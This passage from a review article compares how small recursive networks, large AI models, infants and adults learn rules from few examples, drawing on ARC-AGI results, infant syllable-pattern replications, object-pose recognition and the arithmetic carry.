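| Vote, with one blank identifier for all puzzles | 0.00% |
| Vote, with a random wrong identifier | 0.00% |

About a quarter of the model's score therefore came from the vote, which uses symmetries that people supplied. Replacing the identifier removes all information about the puzzle's rule, which makes the zeros less surprising. They still show that the released model can't solve a new puzzle without first training on its demonstrations.

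Roye-Azar and colleagues also read out the model's answer after each of its repeated steps. The answer was correct on 38.25% of the puzzles after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, and further steps did not help. They conclude that the trained model behaves much like an ordinary single-pass network on these puzzles, though they tested only one model.

In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026), a TRM with attention solved 2.5% of Sudoku puzzles after one pass, 55.5% after four, 71.9% after 16 and 79.8% after 128. The two studies count steps differently, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that repetition helps more on Sudoku, where each deduction depends on earlier ones.

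### What made the earlier model work

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had reached similar conclusions about HRM. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with a published 41% on public ones. On hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks it scored 2%. The foundation's researchers then varied the parts of the system:

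- An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training loop, came within about five points of HRM. The fast and slow networks therefore contributed little.
- Raising the number of passes from one to two during training added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score. A model trained with many passes gained more than 15 points even when it made only one pass in the test.
- Training on the evaluation puzzles alone, without 560 other puzzles, lowered the score only from 41% to 31%. Most of the model's ability therefore came from practising on the demonstrations of the puzzles it had to solve.
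- With 300 transformed copies, the model did almost as well as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within four points of the best score.

ARC Prize's analysis of HRM found that transformed copies helped more in training than in voting, whereas Roye-Azar and colleagues measured a gain of almost 11 points from voting with TRM. The two results are compatible. ARC Prize reduced the number of votes step by step, while Roye-Azar and colleagues compared 1,000 answers with a single one, and a small number of votes may already provide most of the benefit.

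The effect of passes in training suggests another reason reuse helps. Training the network to correct its own drafts seems to improve its first draft too, perhaps because all the passes adjust the same weights.

### Building in the symmetry of digits and colours

Freinschlag and colleagues built one of these symmetries into a recursive model, so the model no longer has to learn it from recoloured copies. TRM has a separate trainable vector for each digit, whereas the new model gives every cell one slot for each digit. If a cell in a four-by-four Sudoku contains a 1, its slots are (d, 0, 0, 0), where d is the same trained vector for every digit. If we exchange 1 and 4, the slots become (0, 0, 0, d).

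Attention then runs both between cells and between the slots within each cell. Attention without position signals treats the slots as an unordered set, so swapping two digits in the puzzle swaps them in the answer, whatever the weights. The model has only two million weights, but its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols.

All the models in the comparison trained only on nine-by-nine puzzles, 1,000 of them with 1,000 reshuffled versions each.

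| Puzzle size | HRM | TRM with attention | Model with digit symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, fully solved | 0% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 9 × 9, fully solved | 63.5% | 71.9% | 93.7% |
| 16 × 16, fully solved | cannot run | cannot run | 0% |
| 16 × 16, empty cells correct | cannot run | cannot run | 52.0% |

HRM and TRM have no vectors for the symbols 10 to 16, which is the same problem as with unseen letters. The new model avoids this problem because it uses the same vector d for new symbols as for old ones. It solved none of the larger puzzles, but guessing would fill only about 6% of the empty cells correctly.

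The result on small puzzles is the best evidence that the symmetry helps. The gain on nine-by-nine puzzles is harder to interpret. When the researchers let each digit start with its own vector, which breaks the exact symmetry, the model still solved 89.7%. The layout with slots and the training settings therefore seem to account for much of the improvement over TRM. When the two models swapped settings, the symmetric model fell to 68.4% and TRM to 0%.

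On ARC-AGI-1 the symmetric model scored 45.3%, about the same as TRM's 44.6%, but it used only eight transformed copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000, because its built-in symmetry replaced the recolourings. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 7.1% against TRM's 7.8%, which is no real difference on 120 puzzles.

Colour puzzles also needed an exception. A rule such as "turn red cells blue" treats red and blue differently, so swapping colours leaves the puzzle valid only if we swap them in the demonstrations too. Freinschlag and colleagues therefore gave each puzzle's identifier a vector for every colour. These vectors start out equal, but training can make them differ.

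Mazes don't have this symmetry, because walls and open cells are not interchangeable. The model solved no mazes with the symmetry enforced, but it solved 88.8%, slightly more than TRM, when each kind of cell had its own vector.

### Training without transformed copies

Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a recursive model with 13.6 million weights on Sudoku without any transformed copies, and it solved 98.41% of the test puzzles. They used the dataset's full training set instead of 1,000 puzzles, so this shows that recursion works without augmentation when real examples are plentiful. The result doesn't show that recursion can find the symmetries from a few examples. On ARC-AGI, where puzzles are scarce, they kept the 1,000 transformed copies and scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67% on ARC-AGI-2.

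The main change was to limit how far each repeat can move the network's memory, using a learned gate and a cap on the size of each update. This keeps small errors from building up over many repeats. On Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to their neighbours, these and other measures cut the variation between random starts from about three percentage points to 0.1.

The Game of Life should suit a recursive model well, because its rule is the same at every time step. The task was to predict the grid after a given number of steps. TRM got only 7.1% of cases right, no better than a network without repeats (8.2%), while the new model got 66.1%. The new model did equally well when asked to predict up to ten steps further than it had seen for that grid in training. Reusing one network fits the task, but whether it learns the rule depends on how it is trained.

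Another test used arithmetic puzzles with the operators missing. For example, given the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and the result 16, the network must recover (3 + 5) × 2. Training used results up to 101, and a harder test used results from 102 to 201.

| Model | Results up to 101 | Results from 102 to 201 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 98.8% | 36.2% |
| New model, chosen gradient setting | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| New model, another gradient setting | 99.6% | 17.9% |

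The last two rows come from the same network, and the gradient passes through the same number of repeats in both, but at different positions in the loop. Good results inside the training range are therefore weak evidence of which version learned a rule that extends beyond it. The 71.2% is probably somewhat optimistic, because Shakhvalieva and colleagues chose the setting that did best on this same test among eight runs. They also describe their baselines as retrained, yet some of their TRM scores match the published ones exactly, including 87.4% on Sudoku and 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The improvement over TRM is therefore less certain on those tests.

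### Several attempts in parallel

TRM always follows the same path from a given puzzle, so it cannot recover if that path leads to a wrong answer. Baek and colleagues add random noise to the memory at every step, and the network learns how much to add and in which direction. They can then run the model many times and take the most common answer.

On Sudoku-Extreme, one run of the new model solved 86.6% of puzzles on average, and a vote over 20 runs solved 96.1%. TRM's score rose to 92.1% when it used about the same amount of computation in one long run of 320 passes. A vote over TRM runs that started from random memories scored 91.2%. On ARC-AGI, the new model used the usual vote over transformed copies and scored 50.3% on the first set and 9.5% on the second.

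Noise helps most when a puzzle has several correct answers. One task was to finish placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. TRM found a valid placement in 66.8% of cases and the noisy model in 99.5%, with a single run each. A network without noise can give only one answer to a puzzle, even when its training examples show several.

### ARC scores at the end of 2026

Small recursive models no longer compete with the best systems on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task, while TRM scored 7.8% on the public tasks, which was still respectable for its size. The TRM paper took first place among the competition's papers.

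| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | October 2025 | 7.8% |
| Competition winner | November 2025 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 83.3% |
| Model of Shakhvalieva and colleagues | September 2026 | 11.7% |
| Competition winner | December 2026 | 91.25% |

The figures for the OpenAI and Google models are from IntuitionLabs, which also lists a system from Confluence Lab at 97.9%. The latest competition result is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The scores are not strictly comparable because the systems had different sets of tasks and different budgets.

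ARC-AGI-3, which started in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that come without rules or a stated goal. The best score was 7.8% until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different set-up, a "Provider Adapter". According to Faisal, by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a special set-up, and the winner of the separate competition had scored 72.56%.

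These scores do not measure sample efficiency. The large models learned from enormous amounts of text and other data before they were given any puzzles, while TRM started from random weights and trained only on puzzles. Faisal attributes the 2026 gains partly to adaptation at test time, which is also how TRM learns the rule of each ARC puzzle.

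## Do people find rules from few examples in the same way?

A person who solves an ARC puzzle from three demonstrations draws on years of earlier experience, much as a large language model draws on its training text. Infants have much less experience, so psychologists have studied them for evidence that people can learn a rule from very few examples.

### Infants and syllable patterns

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played three-syllable sequences to seven-month-old infants for two minutes. Some infants heard 16 sequences of the form ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard 16 of the form ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard both patterns with new syllables. Each test sequence played for as long as the infant looked towards it, so looking time measured interest. In the first experiment, the infants listened 40% longer on average to the new pattern. Across three experiments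 with 16 infants each, 46 of the 48 listened longer to the new pattern. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can learn abstract rules, which the simple recurrent networks of the time could not. Mitchell and Bowers later gave the same patterns to their networks.

Two large replications have since failed to find the effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, played the original sounds to 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories and found no difference in looking time. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed 650 of them. They used newly recorded syllables that infants from many language backgrounds should be able to tell apart. They found no effect, regardless of the infants' age, their exposure to several languages or how looking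 was measured. Only one of the 31 samples showed an effect significantly different from zero, which is about what chance would produce.

Visser and colleagues found no significant effect. More importantly, their 95% confidence interval runs from 3% more looking at the new pattern to 2% more at the familiar one, far from the 40% difference in the original experiment.

Other studies had supported the original finding, though less strongly. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) combined the results of 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the three original experiments. It also found signs that researchers had left failed attempts unpublished, which would inflate the average.

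Infants may still be able to learn such rules despite these failures, because looking time is an indirect measure. Related projects are now trying pupil size and brain activity. But as Visser and colleagues point out, if an infant has learned "ABA for any A and B", its response should not depend on the particular syllables. For now, the infant experiment is a poor benchmark for how few examples a network should need.

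An older study by Gerken, which Geambașu and colleagues describe, shows how the choice of examples could matter. Nine-month-olds heard only four different sequences. They extended the pattern to new syllables after "le di le, wi je wi, ji li ji, de we de", but not after "le di le, wi di wi, ji di ji, de di de". The second set fits both the rule ABA and the narrower rule "the middle syllable is di", so a sensible learner would be unsure which to apply. However, Gerken's infants preferred the familiar pattern, whereas those of Marcus and colleagues preferred the new one. A pilot with seven-month-olds and the full set of sequences had failed.

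### What newborns can do

Seven-month-olds have already heard a lot of speech, and critics of the 1999 study argued that this earlier learning could explain the result. One reply is that newborns show a similar ability. According to *Brain responses to repetition-based rule-learning do not exhibit sex differences* (2024), newborns can tell sequences with a repeated syllable from random ones, and can tell ABB, AAB and ABA apart.

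Visser and colleagues describe the newborn evidence more narrowly. In the study they cite, newborns responded to the difference between ABB and ABC, where all three syllables differ, but not to the difference between ABA and ABC. A brain that detects immediate repetition would produce this result without representing any general pattern. The newborns also heard many examples. *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Repetition Enhancement and Suppression Effects in the Newborn Brain* (2015) describes an earlier experiment in which newborns heard 140 different sequences of each kind.

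If newborns are sensitive to repetition, that sensitivity is part of their inductive bias, much like the architecture of a network. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, note that ABA, ABB and AAB all involve a repeated syllable. A learner with a built-in detector for repeats only has to learn where the repeat occurs, which takes far fewer examples than discovering that repeats matter.

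### Adults and identity rules

The letter puzzle about YY and YZ has an intuitive answer, but Tupper and Shahriari did not know whether anyone had run that exact experiment. The closest evidence comes from two artificial-language experiments in Gallagher (2013), *Learning the identity effect as an artificial language*. People learned a distinction between identical and non-identical pairs of consonants better than an arbitrary distinction, and they extended it to new pairs. Gallagher concludes that a model of learning needs an explicit representation of identity. However, Geiger and colleagues' networks learned equality from random vectors, which suggests that this is not the only possibility.

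Adults have spent their lives judging whether things are the same, as when they decide whether two socks match, an example from Tupper and Shahriari. An adult given the copying task that Mitchell and Bowers gave to networks also starts with the symmetry that a fully connected network lacks.

Suppose an adult considers only eight familiar rules, such as "the letters are the same" or "the letters are in alphabetical order", and each example rules out half of those that remain. Three examples then leave a single rule. A learner that allows any labelling of the 676 two-letter words starts with 2^676 possibilities, and three labels still leave 2^673. The adult needs few examples because earlier experience, or an inborn bias, has already narrowed the possibilities to a short list.

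### Objects in unusual poses

Perin and Deny's networks failed on digits in an unfamiliar pose, but people seem to find such problems easy. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people and AI models directly in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, both upright and rotated, and asked 24 adults and 12 AI models to choose between two names for each picture.

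| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The two time-limited groups saw each picture briefly, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupted further processing. People with unlimited time took two seconds on average.

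The choice of pictures was somewhat unfair to the networks. The researchers used another network, EfficientNet, to find the poses, and it had got nearly half of the turned pictures they chose wrong. The five vision networks scored 54.2% on those and 80.0% on the ones that EfficientNet got right. People were almost perfect on both sets, so they still did better than the networks on the second. The models date from 2024 and earlier, and Gemini's result shows that the gap between networks and people was already closing.

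The effect of time suggests that people do more than match a picture to stored ones. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which the time people took to name a sketch grew in proportion to its rotation from upright. They suggest that the extra time lets the brain gather more evidence, or pass signals repeatedly through the same areas, which the five vision networks cannot do. Repeated processing would be a form of weight sharing over time, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

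People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds also made different mistakes from the networks, despite scoring similarly. All the vision networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

The orbit argument does not fully cover this task. Turning an object in space is reversible, but the change it makes to a picture is not, because parts of the object disappear from view. A photograph of the front of a lawnmower does not determine what its back looks like, so to recognise the back, a viewer needs knowledge of lawnmowers or of solid objects in general.

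### How much have people already seen?

The people in this study were 19 to 54 years old. At three glances a second for 16 hours a day, they would have had between 1.2 and 3.4 billion glances at the world. SWAG, the best of the five vision networks, had trained on 3.6 billion images but scored only 70.1% on unusual poses. By this rough count, people do not learn from vastly less visual data than the largest networks.

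This weakens the claim that people are more efficient, but it also counters the objection that experience alone explains their success, because SWAG had as much experience by this measure and did much worse. The kind of data may matter more than the amount. When people turn an object in their hands, they see it from a series of nearby angles, whereas photo collections mostly show different objects in their usual positions.

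Children also start learning to add with a lot of prior knowledge. According to Dawes and colleagues, people learn the order of the numbers before they learn arithmetic, and counting in a base is among the earliest milestones. Teachers then show the method and write one number above the other so that the matching digits line up. Children, unlike the small GRU, don't have to infer the column rule from finished sums. Papazov and colleagues' networks are a closer comparison because they learned from the recorded steps of a calculation, and they needed only 225 examples for decimal addition. They started with no knowledge of numbers, but they made far more passes over their examples than a child could.

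### Does a far-reaching rule require a symmetry?

Dawes and colleagues argue that people's ability to extend such rules depends on symmetry. They claim that radical generalisation is possible if and only if the function respects a known symmetry. The orbit argument supports the "if" part. Their argument for the "only if" part is that, without equivariance, the group gives no way to get from the examples to the rest of their orbits.

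A learner who knows the shift symmetry of addition well enough to apply it for every shift k can already add. This symmetry means that f(n + k, m) = f(n, m) + k, and the same holds for the second number. A learner can therefore get 478 + 256 from 0 + 0 = 0 by shifting the first number by 478 and the second by 256. But applying these shifts to the answer means adding 256 to 478, which is the original problem.

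The argument becomes useful if the learner knows only the shift by one, which is counting. Since f(n, m + 1) = f(n, m) + 1, a child can find 478 + 256 by counting 256 steps on from 478, though the column method takes only three steps. So the symmetry lets a few known facts determine infinitely many sums, but only for a learner who can already count without limit.

Having *some* symmetry is also too weak a condition, because bad rules have symmetries too. For example, suppose a rule adds numbers up to 99 correctly but answers 0 if either number is larger. We can shuffle the pairs that contain a larger number among themselves, and the answer is still 0. The claim therefore needs a symmetry that the learner has independent reasons to expect.

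The "only if" direction has clearer exceptions. Consider the rule "say yes if the string contains a 1 anywhere". Reordering the symbols never changes the answer, but it doesn't change the string's length either, so this symmetry can't help a learner generalize from short strings to long ones. Yet by the result on finite-state machines used earlier for column addition, a learner restricted to two memory states that is correct on every string of up to three symbols is correct on strings of every length. The limit on memory makes this generalization possible, and no later symbol can undo the effect of reading a 1.

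Rules of pronunciation are a less decisive case. Tupper and Shahriari observe that such rules are usually not reversible. If a rule turns a final d into t and leaves a final t alone, a final t in the output could have come from either letter. But the rule can still respect a symmetry, because changing the earlier letters of a word changes the output in the same way, so it is compatible with the claim.

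The "only if" is defensible for learners that assume nothing except symmetry, as Dawes and colleagues specify. For learners in general, the evidence supports the broader claim that generalizing far beyond the examples takes a strong assumption, and symmetry is one of several kinds.

### Kripke's problem

Kripke's sceptic doubts that finitely many sums can show that someone is adding. Dawes and colleagues answer that constructing a number system from the axioms of group theory determines how to continue, though they say that stating the axioms addresses the problem without necessarily solving it.

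The caution is justified, because the group axioms don't rule out every alternative to ordinary addition. Addition modulo one billion agrees with ordinary addition on every pair of three-digit numbers, and it also forms a group, since it is associative, it has a zero and every number has an inverse.

The assumption that every column works like the one before it rules out addition modulo one billion, which discards the carry from the ninth column and keeps all the others. Weight sharing over time builds in part of this assumption, and in the experiments on addition, training favoured the simple rule over rules that count columns. We cannot inspect people's weights, but we can ask them to explain the rule or work out a longer sum. Neither test would satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can always invent a rival rule that differs at some length no one has tested. To compare learners, we only need to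 know which rival rules each can represent and which it prefers.

### Why do people carry 1?

Dawes and colleagues suggest that people everywhere carry 1 because it is the easiest carry to learn. It has the simplest table, it is associative at every length, and it matches the order of the digits. They support this with their network experiments and offer no historical evidence.

Their other carry functions fall into three groups, and learnability is a plausible explanation for only one of them.

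Most of the alternatives are the irregular functions, which are not always associative. Someone who used one to add long numbers would sometimes get different totals by adding the same three amounts in a different order. That would make the method useless for keeping accounts even if it were easy to learn, so its incorrectness is enough to rule it out.

The other single-value functions differ from the ordinary carry only in the names of the digits. We carry 1 only because we write "1" for a single unit. In base 10, we could carry 3 if we counted 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, so that 3 meant one and 6 meant two. People who counted this way would presumably find it natural to carry 3. An ordinal encoding doesn't favour 1 in itself either, since the network learned other carries faster when the digits were reordered.

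Balanced digits, which include negative values, are the only serious alternative. They work at any length and need fewer carries than ordinary digits, yet the networks learned them less well, which supports the explanation based on learning. A simpler explanation is that anyone who puts objects into groups of ten and counts the groups will carry 1, because a full group is one group. Balanced digits require negative quantities, which have no obvious meaning when counting objects. Both explanations predict that people carry 1, so the fact that they do doesn't favor either one.

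One of the reasons that Dawes and colleagues give also conflicts with their measurements. They conclude that the ordinary carry gives learners more practice because it produces carries most often. It does produce them more often than balanced digits do, but less often than the irregular functions.

A better test would teach adults addition with unfamiliar symbols, using either ordinary or balanced digits, and count the examples each group needed. But familiarity with the ordinary carry would give the ordinary-digit group an advantage, so the counts would reflect earlier experience as well as ease of learning.

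### Few examples after wide training

Large language models can now apply new rules from a handful of examples, as the scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-2 show. One explanation is that broad training gives these models general mechanisms for handling abstract relations, which they then apply to the examples. Dawes and colleagues cite two studies that point this way. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could solve analogy problems at or above the human level. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning in large language models* (2025), by Yang and colleagues, looked for the internal basis of such abilities. Dawes and colleagues, who share an author, Jonathan Cohen, with that paper, say its results appear to support simple forms of symbolic computation. They add that the symmetries behind many other abilities remain unclear.

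Some evidence also suggests that these abilities are less abstract than they look. A model that has learned a fully abstract rule should apply it equally well to any symbols. Yet Lazić and colleagues' small pretrained model learned much more slowly with tokens it had never seen, and the large models that Bie and colleagues tested often misaligned long numbers. Models from 2026 may do better on both.

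An adult and a large model both need two or three examples in the puzzle itself, but the model has usually seen far more text beforehand. Even the modest networks of Fu and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens, which a person hearing 20,000 words a day would need about a thousand years to hear. In vision, the totals for people and networks are much closer, according to the estimate for SWAG. The claim by Dawes and colleagues that networks need considerably more data than people is therefore well supported for language, but less so for images.

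A network that starts from random weights has no clear human counterpart, since newborns may already be sensitive to repetition. An adult with three examples is more like a pretrained model with three examples in its prompt. Both benefit from familiar material, so a fair comparison would need rules and symbols that are new to both.
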